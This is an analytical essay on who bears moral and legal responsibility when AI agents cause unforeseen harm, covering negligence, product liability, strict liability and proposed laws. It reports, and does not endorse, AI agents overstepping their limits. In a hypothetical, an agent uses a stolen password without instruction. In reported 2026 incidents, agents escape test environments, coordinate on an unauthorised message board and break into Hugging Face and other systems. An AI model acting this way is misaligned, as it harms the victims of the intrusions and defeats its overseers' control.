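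Even a company that wanted the harm might not be responsible for it. In one example, a Mafia boss plans to murder a rival at a wedding, but his toddler shoots the rival first with a gun the child thinks is a toy. The boss did not murder the rival, because his intention to kill him did not cause the death.

The comparison with the neuroscientist is not convincing in the refrigeration case because it assumes that the members impose their will on the company, whereas the firm's voting rule produced a result that most of the managers opposed. The example of the Mafia boss suggests a fairer test, which is whether something about the company brought about the harm. The refrigeration firm seems to meet this test, since its policy and voting rule put the agent into service. By contrast, if a rival had planted a saboteur in the firm who secretly reprogrammed the agent, the firm's own decisions might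 have had little to do with the outcome.

Bhargava and Velasquez also insist that if companies are agents, they must be capable of having excuses. This makes it harder for corporate agency to close the responsibility gap. A company can know things that no single employee knows, because it can combine test results, complaints and incident reports from every department. It can also do things that no employee can do alone, such as paying for a larger trial. But if nobody could have foreseen the restart even with all of this information, the company has the same excuse that an individual would have. Treating the company as an agent therefore helps with the problem of many hands, but much less with Matthias's problem, where the relevant knowledge does not exist anywhere.

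The law faces a version of this difficulty. Petrin (2026) finds that existing corporate liability doctrines can broadly adapt to AI, but that rules that depend on finding a particular human at fault become harder to apply as systems grow more opaque and autonomous.

### Five layers of human choice

Several companies often contribute to an AI system, so even a theory of corporate responsibility needs a way to divide responsibility among them. Hilbert (2026) offers one in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (PNAS). He discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI. He argues that every AI system starts with human intentions, because somebody must choose what it optimises for before it can learn anything, and he divides the choices that follow into five layers. The right-hand column below applies these layers to the blackout.

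| Layer | What people choose | In the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system optimises for | The developer chose the goals it used to train the model |
| 1. Training and alignment | The data, the design and the feedback that shape the system's behaviour | The developer decided which behaviour to reward and correct |
| 2. Deployment | The task, the audience, the instructions and the safeguards | The refrigeration firm told the agent to cut bills and let it start every compressor |
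| 3. User interaction | Particular prompts and requests | The warehouse operators set the temperatures they needed |
| 4. Duty of care | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Nobody monitored the warehouses' combined demand for power |

At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the party acted intentionally and how specific its intention was (*attribution*), whether its choices led to the harm and whether that kind of harm was foreseeable (*causation*), and what share of the responsibility it bears (*apportionment*).

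Hilbert explains the first question with dice. Someone who makes a die that can only land on one number intends that number, while someone who makes a fair die chooses only the range of results and their odds. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides, whose odds the developer has shaped. The developer didn't choose the particular words that hurt someone, but it chose the process that produced them, and it can be reckless or negligent about the dangerous results that process sometimes gives.

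Responsibility can usually be traced to a person or a company when the harm comes from an identifiable choice. Hilbert mentions a healthcare algorithm meant to find patients who needed extra care, which gave sicker Black patients less access to it than White patients. Nobody intended this, but the designers had trained the algorithm to predict past healthcare costs instead of health needs, so an investigator can trace the bias to that decision. Hilbert also discusses a cybersecurity test in which the operator had switched off an AI agent's safety controls. The agent escaped from its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into another company in order to improve its score. The choice of target may have surprised the operator, but hacking was a foreseeable result of removing the safeguards from a hacking agent.

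The refrigeration agent is a harder case, because whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes it. Hilbert says that the specific outcome need not be foreseeable, as long as the *category* of harm was. The firm should have foreseen "harm from switching heavy electrical equipment on and off", but perhaps nobody could have foreseen "a simultaneous restart that trips a substation". A category as broad as "something going wrong" would make every accident foreseeable, while a very narrow one would make almost none so. Hilbert gives no general rule for choosing the category. Courts face the same issue, and Abungu (2026) proposes that US judges settle part of it with clear rules that favour injured people.

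If a harm falls outside every category that any of the parties could reasonably have foreseen, Hilbert would still say that the chain of human intention is unbroken. He thinks it would break only if a system could replace its own objective with one that did not derive from any human, and he says that no existing system can do this. But Matthias's examples do not involve such a system. His elevator still operates to reduce waiting times, as its makers intended, and it leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. The fact that human intentions shaped a system does not show that any human is to blame for what it did. On Hilbert's own scale, blame falls as foreseeability falls, so when no category of harm was foreseeable, no one is to blame, though strict liability could still make someone pay.

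He also quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people intend the means they choose to achieve their ends. This is true of people who choose the means themselves, but the refrigeration firm chose only the end, lower bills, and left the means to the agent. The surge was also a side effect rather than a means of saving money.

Tracing the layers may also be difficult in practice. Jordi Weinstock, a senior advisor at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Harvard Magazine that when an agent divides a task among thousands of subagents, no human can easily reconstruct the decisions that followed. Hilbert accepts that the chain will lengthen as AI systems direct each other. He also acknowledges legal gaps in dividing responsibility among suppliers and in letting victims prove fault inside an opaque model, but he treats these as practical problems that reforms could fix.

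### Blaming the nearest human

Hilbert assigns the duty of care in his last layer partly to operators and users. He suggests that a clear warning about a rare danger might be enough to shift responsibility from a system's designer to its user. That is fair if the user can do something about the danger, but otherwise she may take the blame for a failure that other people designed.

In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest operator may absorb the blame for a failure, and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, despite having had little control over what happened.

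One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings. They let the plane stall, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that public accounts of the crash focused on those mistakes and paid too little attention to how automation had changed the pilots' job. They had spent most of their time supervising a computer, and then had to take over with almost no warning in conditions it could not handle.

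Rules that require human oversight can create crumple zones too. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) observes that in government, the "human in the loop" often appears only at the end of a chain of decisions, to review results that other people's objectives have already shaped. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a machine-learning system produces risk scores for child welfare screening. If an official approved a bad recommendation from a system like this, people could easily say that she made the decision, even if she had no practical way to tell that the score was wrong.

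Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's own theory of responsibility could have the same effect. They argue that a machine has no right to act freely, because it can't respect other people's rights or suffer punishment for violating them. It can act only because its user lends it her right to act, so she must answer for what it does. They hope this will indirectly push companies to make safer machines. The proposal has some appeal when the user is a company that profits from the machine, but it would also blame a passenger in a self-driving car, who may have had no way to check the software or prevent the crash.

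A company can also be a crumple zone. Suppose the developer of the model inside the refrigeration agent knew that the model tended to act on many machines at once, but its terms of sale put all responsibility on customers. The refrigeration firm would then absorb blame that the developer partly deserved. The reply that the deployer chose to use the model is fair only if the deployer could have found out how the model behaves.

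### Gaps worth having

It may be better to leave a responsibility gap open than to blame someone who had little control. Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) and argues that we should sometimes welcome such gaps. Some moral choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important. People may respond by denying that anything was lost, handing the decision to someone else, or deciding for themselves and bearing the guilt, and each response has drawbacks. Danaher suggests that handing some of these choices to machines could reduce those drawbacks, provided we accept that nobody will then be fully responsible for the result.

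If a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it equally, the doctor who chooses between them may feel for the rest of her life that she killed the other patient. A machine could apply an agreed rule and spare her this. But somebody must still write the rule, and the hospital must answer for whether it is fair. This argument for using a machine also applies only when every option is defensible. The refrigeration firm was trying to save money on electricity, which did not require it to test one warehouse at a time. A company should not escape blame by calling an ordinary business decision a tragic one.

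Lauwaert and Oimann give different reasons why a gap might be tolerable. People hold each other responsible partly to prevent further harm, and a programmer may be able to do that by correcting the system, without punishing anyone. People also blame wrongdoers to show respect for the victim, but they can do so in other ways, such as by holding a funeral. Both points are reasonable, but a correction after a catastrophe comes too late for its victims, and a funeral would not give the families of Sparrow's surrendering soldiers the reasons he thinks they are owed.

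### What remains when the owner is a company

A company has fewer excuses than an individual. It usually decides whether to deploy a system, it can pay for tests, and it can combine what its employees separately know. If it ignores a foreseeable kind of harm, it is to blame even if it could not have predicted the particular accident. This applies to wrong advice from a chatbot and a cyclist hit by a self-driving car. It probably applies to the blackout too, since a firm that runs hundreds of large compressors should consider what happens when they all start together.

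A responsibility gap remains when a company has taken reasonable care and its system causes a kind of harm that nobody could have been expected to foresee. The company may still owe compensation, an explanation and a promise to fix the system, and it may have accepted those duties in advance. But it does not deserve blame, and looking to a more senior executive or another supplier would not find someone who does.

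This gap is smaller than the one Matthias described, and it shrinks as people learn from accidents. After the first blackout, every firm that uses a similar agent knows that simultaneous restarts happen, and a firm that allowed a second blackout would have no excuse. This is less reassuring when the first accident of its kind is a catastrophe.

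## When does the law make an owner liable for harm it did not intend or foresee?

Liability does not require blame, so victims may still have a claim when a careful company's system causes an accident of a kind nobody could foresee. Whether they do depends on the type of claim. The main types are negligence, product liability, vicarious liability, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and claims under statutes that require intent, such as anti-hacking laws.

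We can test all five on the blackout by adding one fact. Suppose that a few minutes before the restart, the agent found a former contractor's password in an old maintenance file and used it to log in to the electricity company's server and read the next hour's prices. Nobody had told it to do this, and nobody at the refrigeration firm knew. The dead man's family wants to sue the firm, the model's developer, or both, and the electricity company wants to sue over the intrusion.

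| Claim | What the claimant must prove | How unforeseen behaviour can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm | A reasonable company need not guard against a kind of harm it could not foresee |
| Product liability | A product was defective and the defect caused the harm | A surprising action is not always a defect, and many courts count only foreseeable risks |
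| Vicarious liability | An employee or other agent committed a wrong in the course of the job | An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a legal wrong |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity carried a serious risk that reasonable care could not remove | The danger must usually be of a foreseeable kind |
| Hacking statute | The defendant intentionally entered a computer without permission | The company did not know about the entry |

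### Negligence

The family would not need to show that anyone could have predicted the restart itself. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy knocked one into the hole. The lamp caused an explosion that nobody would have expected, and the boy was badly burned. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed his claim because it was foreseeable that a paraffin lamp could burn a child in some way. By the same reasoning, the family could win if a firm that switches heavy equipment on and off should expect to cause power cuts.

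English judges soon took a narrower view in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964). A worker knocked a cover into a bath of very hot liquid, and a chemical reaction made the liquid erupt and burn a man standing nearby. The injured man lost because a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not. It is hard to say why an eruption differs from a splash more than an explosion differs from a flame. Judges have therefore long faced Hilbert's problem of how broadly to describe a harm, and they have not found a formula for it either.

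The firm could also argue that it owed the man no duty of care. During New York City's blackout of 1977, a tenant fell on the dark stairs of his building. The electricity company, Consolidated Edison, had been grossly negligent, but New York's highest court rejected his claim in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985). The landlord, rather than the tenant, had the contract for lighting the stairs, and the judges feared that liability to everyone in the city would be crushing. The refrigeration firm doesn't supply electricity, and courts elsewhere may disagree, but the case shows that a court can reject a victim's claim partly because the disaster affected so many people.

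Much of the $300 million may not be recoverable anyway. English and American courts rarely award damages in negligence for lost income alone. After a contractor's workers cut the power to an English steelworks, the Court of Appeal decided in 1972 that the steelworks could recover for the metal spoiled in its furnace, but not for the profit on later batches it couldn't make. A shop that lost only income because it had to close during the blackout would probably get nothing.

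Finally, the family would have to show what a reasonable firm would have done. Calo told Axios that this is harder while norms for AI safety are still emerging, though he expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Ordinary mistakes are easier to prove. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's survey of the existing rules, describes a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was effectively a separate entity, responsible for its own bad answer. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had told a passenger.

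### Product liability in the United States

A product liability claim is about the condition of the product rather than the conduct of the company. In the United States, this liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its design, like a cracked bottle, although lawyers often call all product liability strict. AI models rarely have manufacturing defects, because every copy is the same. The family would have to challenge the design or the warnings, and many American courts would then ask whether the risk was foreseeable and whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced it. Courts ask similar questions in negligence cases.

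After the blackout, an alternative design would be easy to describe. A limit on how many compressors the agent could start in a minute would have prevented it. But the model's developer could say that it sold a general-purpose model, and that the limit belonged in the software connecting the model to the compressors.

The family would also have to show that the agent is a product, since courts have often treated software as a service or as speech. The leading case so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters, after her fourteen-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. The parties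 settled before trial, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The refrigeration agent may be easier to classify than a chatbot, because the family's complaint does not concern anything it said.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, the bill would define AI systems as products and let claimants sue their developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of warranty, and under strict liability. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a court could infer a design defect without proof of a specific fault if the incident was of a kind that a defect ordinarily causes. This would help the family if they couldn't work out why the model had restarted everything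 at once, but it would help less if the accident was the first of its kind, because nobody could say what ordinarily causes such accidents. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, individuals, groups of claimants, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue in federal court.

### Product liability in the European Union

The revised EU Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and AI systems. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, the date by which EU countries had to write it into national law. A claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In deciding this, a court must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after its release.

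The directive also makes a claim easier to prove. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant has shown that a defect or causal link is likely, the court can presume it. The company then has to rebut that presumption.

A maker can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the maker controlled the product, although countries may restrict this defence. The maker's own ignorance of the defect is not enough. A trial on ten warehouses would probably have revealed the refrigeration agent's defect, so the defence would fail. It would be more plausible if the agent behaved dangerously only in circumstances that no existing test could reproduce.

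Under the directive, only human beings can claim compensation. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data, but not for property or data they use only for professional purposes. If the blackout happened in Europe, the dead man's family could have a claim, but a supermarket chain with spoiled food would not. The directive applies to manufacturers, including component makers, so it would cover the maker of the agent and the developer of the model inside it, but not the refrigeration firm if that firm only used the agent. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

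The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped people in some of the remaining cases who sued for fault under national law. Courts could have ordered developers and deployers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European supermarket chain that lost its stock would therefore have to rely on national law, which differs from country to country.

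### Vicarious liability

If a human controller at the firm had carelessly restarted every compressor, the firm would owe damages for her mistake, even if it had trained and supervised her well. An employer is liable for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. It isn't liable when an employee goes off on business of his own, which the English judge in *Joel v. Morison* (1834) called a "frolic".

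Replacing the controller with software may remove this liability. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) cites the standard American statement of agency law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Dickinson Wright conclude that this rule works against companies, because a company can't claim that its own tool was acting outside its job, as it might with an employee. That is true, but the rule also stops the family from claiming that the company is liable for the software's conduct as it would be for an employee's. The owner of a ladder isn't liable every time it falls on someone. A claimant has to show that the owner used it carelessly or that the maker built it badly. If the agent is a tool, the family therefore has to sue for negligence or product liability.

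Some vicarious claims would remain. If an engineer at the firm tested the AI agent carelessly, the firm is liable for her carelessness. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that a company selling AI hiring software, not the software itself, was the employer's agent and could be liable for discrimination.

Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* describes a proposal by law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford, to close this gap. They point out that courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds, and argue that courts could similarly attribute an AI system's conduct to the people and companies behind it without treating the system as a person. To decide whether the conduct counts as intentional, a court would consider how far the system went beyond its instructions, whether it kept pursuing a goal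 despite obstacles, whether it encouraged people to rely on it, how hard the system is to explain, and where it was used.

Under a rule of this kind, the firm's liability for the blackout could depend on whether the restart would have been careless if a human controller had ordered it. It probably would have been, since someone who controls hundreds of compressors should know that they draw a lot of power when they start. The firm would then be liable even if it had chosen and tested the agent carefully. This seems reasonable, because otherwise a firm could reduce its liability just by replacing its employees with agents. However, the comparison doesn't work when a system does something no human could do, such as making ten thousand trades in a second.

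### Abnormally dangerous activities

Courts have imposed strict liability for some dangerous activities since *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and they failed to seal some old mine shafts underneath it. When the reservoir filled, water ran through the shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable. Under the rule from that case, someone who brings a thing onto his land that is likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for that harm even if he took care, provided his use of the land is not a natural one.

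American courts developed this into a rule about abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under a widely used version, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Electric cooling is very common and normally safe, so the family's claim would almost certainly fail. A claim against the developer of a much more powerful system would have a better chance. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. A claimant could use statements like this to argue that developers knew their activity was abnormally dangerous.

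Strict liability under the rule in *Rylands* applies only if the defendant could have foreseen the kind of damage that occurred. The House of Lords set this limit in *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), where a tannery's solvent had seeped into the ground and contaminated a water supply over a mile away. The tannery was not liable because it could not have foreseen that kind of damage when the spills happened. If the damage was foreseeable, a defendant may be liable even though it could not have prevented it.

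### Laws against hacking

The electricity company could easily show that something entered its server with a stolen password, but would find it harder to show that anyone intended the access. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. To sue under it, a claimant must also show that the defendant obtained information from a protected computer and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

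The most important ruling so far on AI agents and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) concerns agents that did what their users wanted. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser with an Assistant that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Amazon sued. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, because the customers' permission did not substitute for Amazon's. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order in August.

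The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, so the judges held that it was the customer who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the judges also relied on the rule that courts should read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution.

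The ruling concerned only a temporary order, not the final outcome, and dealt only with the CFAA and a similar California law. The judges left open claims in contract and tort, and said the result might differ for an agent that had more autonomy or communicated directly with a website. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw.

Wu thinks the test should be whose task the agent was doing, not where it was running, since many agents now run on their providers' computers. If the agent was doing the user's task, the provider would normally share the user's right of access, but the provider would lose that protection if it used the session for its own purposes.

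Neither test would help the electricity company much. By the court's reasoning, the refrigeration firm was the user and so may have accessed the server, but not intentionally, because it knew nothing about the password. On Wu's test, the agent was acting for the firm and could share its right of access, but the firm had no right to enter that server, so the entry was unauthorized. Wu would look for the necessary intent in the user who gave the agent its task, which works when a customer asks an agent to buy shoes but not when a firm asks only for lower bills.

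Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that nobody might be liable. His warning is most convincing for statutes that require intent. An electricity company, for example, could still sue a firm for negligence if the firm left old passwords where its AI agent could find them.

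Courts may soon have to decide such cases, after AI agents broke into several companies' systems and government websites in 2026. According to Dickinson Wright, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the claim. Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. His case relies on consumer protection law, which may avoid having to prove an intention to hack.

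### Proposals in the United States and Australia

The Trump administration wants to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, agrees that liability would be more effective than new rules. On 9 October a White House task force warned developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify the consequences.

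A preference for liability leaves open who is liable. Eastland found few precedents on who must pay for damage done by a rogue agent, or on how careful developers have to be. If the administration wants the threat of lawsuits to replace regulation, it has a reason to support statutes that make those lawsuits easier to win. So far, members of Congress have taken the lead on such statutes.

At a hearing on 30 September, several senators called for civil and criminal liability. The next day, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack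 and they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop them.

The bill would therefore replace intent with something closer to negligence. The electricity company could sue the model's developer if the developer had reason to know the model could use stolen passwords, and could sue the refrigeration firm if the agent had been reckless. It is unclear how a court would decide whether software was reckless, though Gervais and Nay's list of factors might help. The bill would not help the dead man's family, because the intrusion did not cause the blackout.

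According to Stanciuc, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would impose a stricter rule, making developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reports that Trahan released it on 7 October to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) groups it with the Hawley–Murphy bill as a proposal about hacking incidents. If the act covers only hacking, the family would again have to rely on the older law.

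Senate negotiators were also working on a broader bill in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care would answer the objection in *Strauss*, provided companies owed it to bystanders as well as customers.

None of these proposals had become law by late November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month and take control in January. This may improve the chances of a liability bill, but President Trump could veto it. The Associated Press notes that he has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

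After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health statistics website, the government commissioned a review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November 2026. One suggestion, which Australia is considering, was a criminal "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit the offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has an offence of this type for companies whose employees or agents bribe foreign officials.

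This approach spares prosecutors from having to find a guilty individual. They would still have to show that the company's precautions were unreasonable, so a company that did everything it reasonably could would not be guilty. So far, the government has agreed only that its agencies should consider options for criminal law reform. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says the government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027. Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* adds that the government has not said how much a company would need to have known to be liable, or how it would divide liability between developers and deployers.

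### The dispute over strict liability

Trahan's draft raises the old question of whether a company should pay for harm it causes despite taking reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that has written a model bill, thinks it should, at least when a powerful AI system causes a catastrophe. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when a few companies hold the evidence about training and safety decisions. Under strict liability, victims would not have to show what a reasonable developer would have done.

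The economist Steven Shavell gave a more general argument in 1980. Suppose a device to stagger the restarts costs $50,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of a $300 million blackout from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. It reduces expected damage by $270,000 a year, so it is worth buying. Under a negligence rule, a company has a reason to buy it only if a court would notice its absence and call that careless. Under strict liability, a company that could pay $300 million would buy it to save money.

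Even with the device, an expected loss of $30,000 a year remains. Suppose the agent saves the company only $20,000 a year after all its costs. Under a negligence rule, the company would run the agent, because it has taken reasonable care and other people bear the remaining risk. Under strict liability, the company would switch the agent off, and society would be $10,000 a year better off. Strict liability therefore affects how much risky activity companies do, as well as how carefully they do it.

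Critics reply that strict liability deters useful work. If the agent also reduces peak electricity demand and saves other customers $15,000 a year, its total benefit of $35,000 exceeds the expected harm. The company would still switch it off, because it pays for all the harm and receives only part of the benefit. This is a serious objection to strict liability for ordinary AI products, which may be worth much more to the public than to their makers. A government could subsidise the public benefits, but it would first have to identify them.

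The objection is weaker when a rule covers only catastrophes, as the Future of Life Institute proposes. Most companies would then face little extra liability, and the exceptions would be companies whose systems could do enormous damage. But the effect of such a rule depends on where legislators set the threshold. If they set it at $500 million, the family of the man who died in the blackout would still have to prove negligence.

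Strict liability cannot make a company guard against a danger that nobody has imagined, but it can give the company a reason to search for such dangers. A negligence rule gives it less reason to search, because a developer that finds a problem and fails to fix it looks worse in court than one that never searched. Courts can reduce this difference by asking what a developer should have known, but they would have to guess what a better investigation would have found.

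Strict liability may also seem unfair to a company that did nothing wrong. Its defenders can answer that an order to pay damages need not accuse anyone of wrongdoing, and that somebody has to bear the loss. If that must be either a careful company that expected to profit from an agent or a victim who had never heard of it, it seems fairer to make the company pay. This argument justifies compensation but not prison. Murphy says his bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time", and a penalty of that kind should require proof of personal fault.

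### Dividing liability along the supply chain

Even supporters of strict liability disagree about which company should pay. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland it is unsettled whether AI companies must keep their models from contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give. Lior told Axios that the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm.

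If only developers were liable, deployers would have less reason to be careful. The AI LEAD Act comes close to making only developers liable. A deployer would be liable mainly if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, and it could ask to be dismissed from the lawsuit if the developer was solvent and within the court's reach. The refrigeration firm used the agent for its intended purpose and did not substantially modify it, but it gave the agent control of every compressor after testing it on one warehouse. Unless a court found the firm independently liable, it would pay nothing, even though it was the company that could most easily have prevented the blackout.

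Holding only deployers liable would create the opposite problem. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use contracts to pass responsibility to smaller companies that can barely test or fix the underlying model. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A deployer under such terms may take the blame for failures it had little power to prevent, like the human operators in Elish's "moral crumple zone".

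A contract like this does not bind the dead man's family, who never signed it. They can sue the developer if the law gives them a claim, and the contract only determines whether the developer can recover the money from the refrigeration firm. The firm has $20 million, so the developer could recover at most a small part of $300 million. These terms therefore protect developers much less against a catastrophe than against small claims. Both the AI LEAD Act and a draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.

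Blackburn's draft would also make the developer and the deployer jointly and severally liable when both contributed to a harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). The victim could collect the full amount from either, and whichever paid could ask the other for its share. If a court found the firm 80 per cent responsible for the blackout and the developer 20 per cent, the family could still collect everything from the developer, which would bear the firm's share too unless the firm reimbursed it.

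Joint liability is hard on a developer whose contribution was small. But if each company owed only its own share, the family would bear the loss when the firm ran out of money, even though they contributed nothing to the blackout. Joint liability also gives a developer a reason to ask who is using its model and for what. It works best when the developer sells access to the model and can refuse a customer or raise the price. A developer that publishes an open-source model can do neither, and it may never learn that the refrigeration firm exists. For such models, a fair rule would put more of the liability on the company that deploys them, unless the developer released a model it knew was dangerous.

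### The part of the gap that a rule can close

Where the gap exists because victims have no legal claim, a legislature can close it. It could, for example, make anyone who deploys an AI agent liable for the physical harm it causes, make the developer jointly liable, and bar both from using the agent's unpredictability as a defence. For the purpose of damages, it could also attribute the agent's intrusions to the company that runs it, whether or not anyone intended them. The dead man's family and the electricity company would then both have a claim against an identifiable defendant, even if everyone had been careful.

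Judges would still have to decide which financial losses qualify for damages and whether the agent caused the harm, which may be difficult when several agents interact. Holding a careful company liable under such a rule would not make it blameworthy. Nor would the rule ensure that the defendant had enough money to pay the family's damages.

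## Can an owner know and control what its systems do?

A company that must pay for every accident still has to learn how to prevent the next one. Before it starts an agent, it needs to foresee what the agent might do. While the agent runs, it needs to notice trouble in time to stop it. After an accident, it needs to reconstruct what happened so that it can warn the victims and make changes. The refrigeration firm did not foresee the simultaneous restart and could not have stopped it in time, but it could probably reconstruct what happened from the agent's logs.

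In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. The disclosures that followed make it possible to compare what the agents did with what the companies knew at the time.

### What the companies knew in 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended each agent to work alone in an isolated environment. Instead, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

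The dates below come from OpenAI's own technical report.

| Date | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw signs of both |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal network | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and found a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
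| 4–5 July | Crashed an internal service with heavy traffic | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service and shut it down, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the importance of the messages |
| 7–8 July | Started a new message board after the tests resumed | OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nobody had noticed |
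| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to discover that OpenAI's agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which was a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

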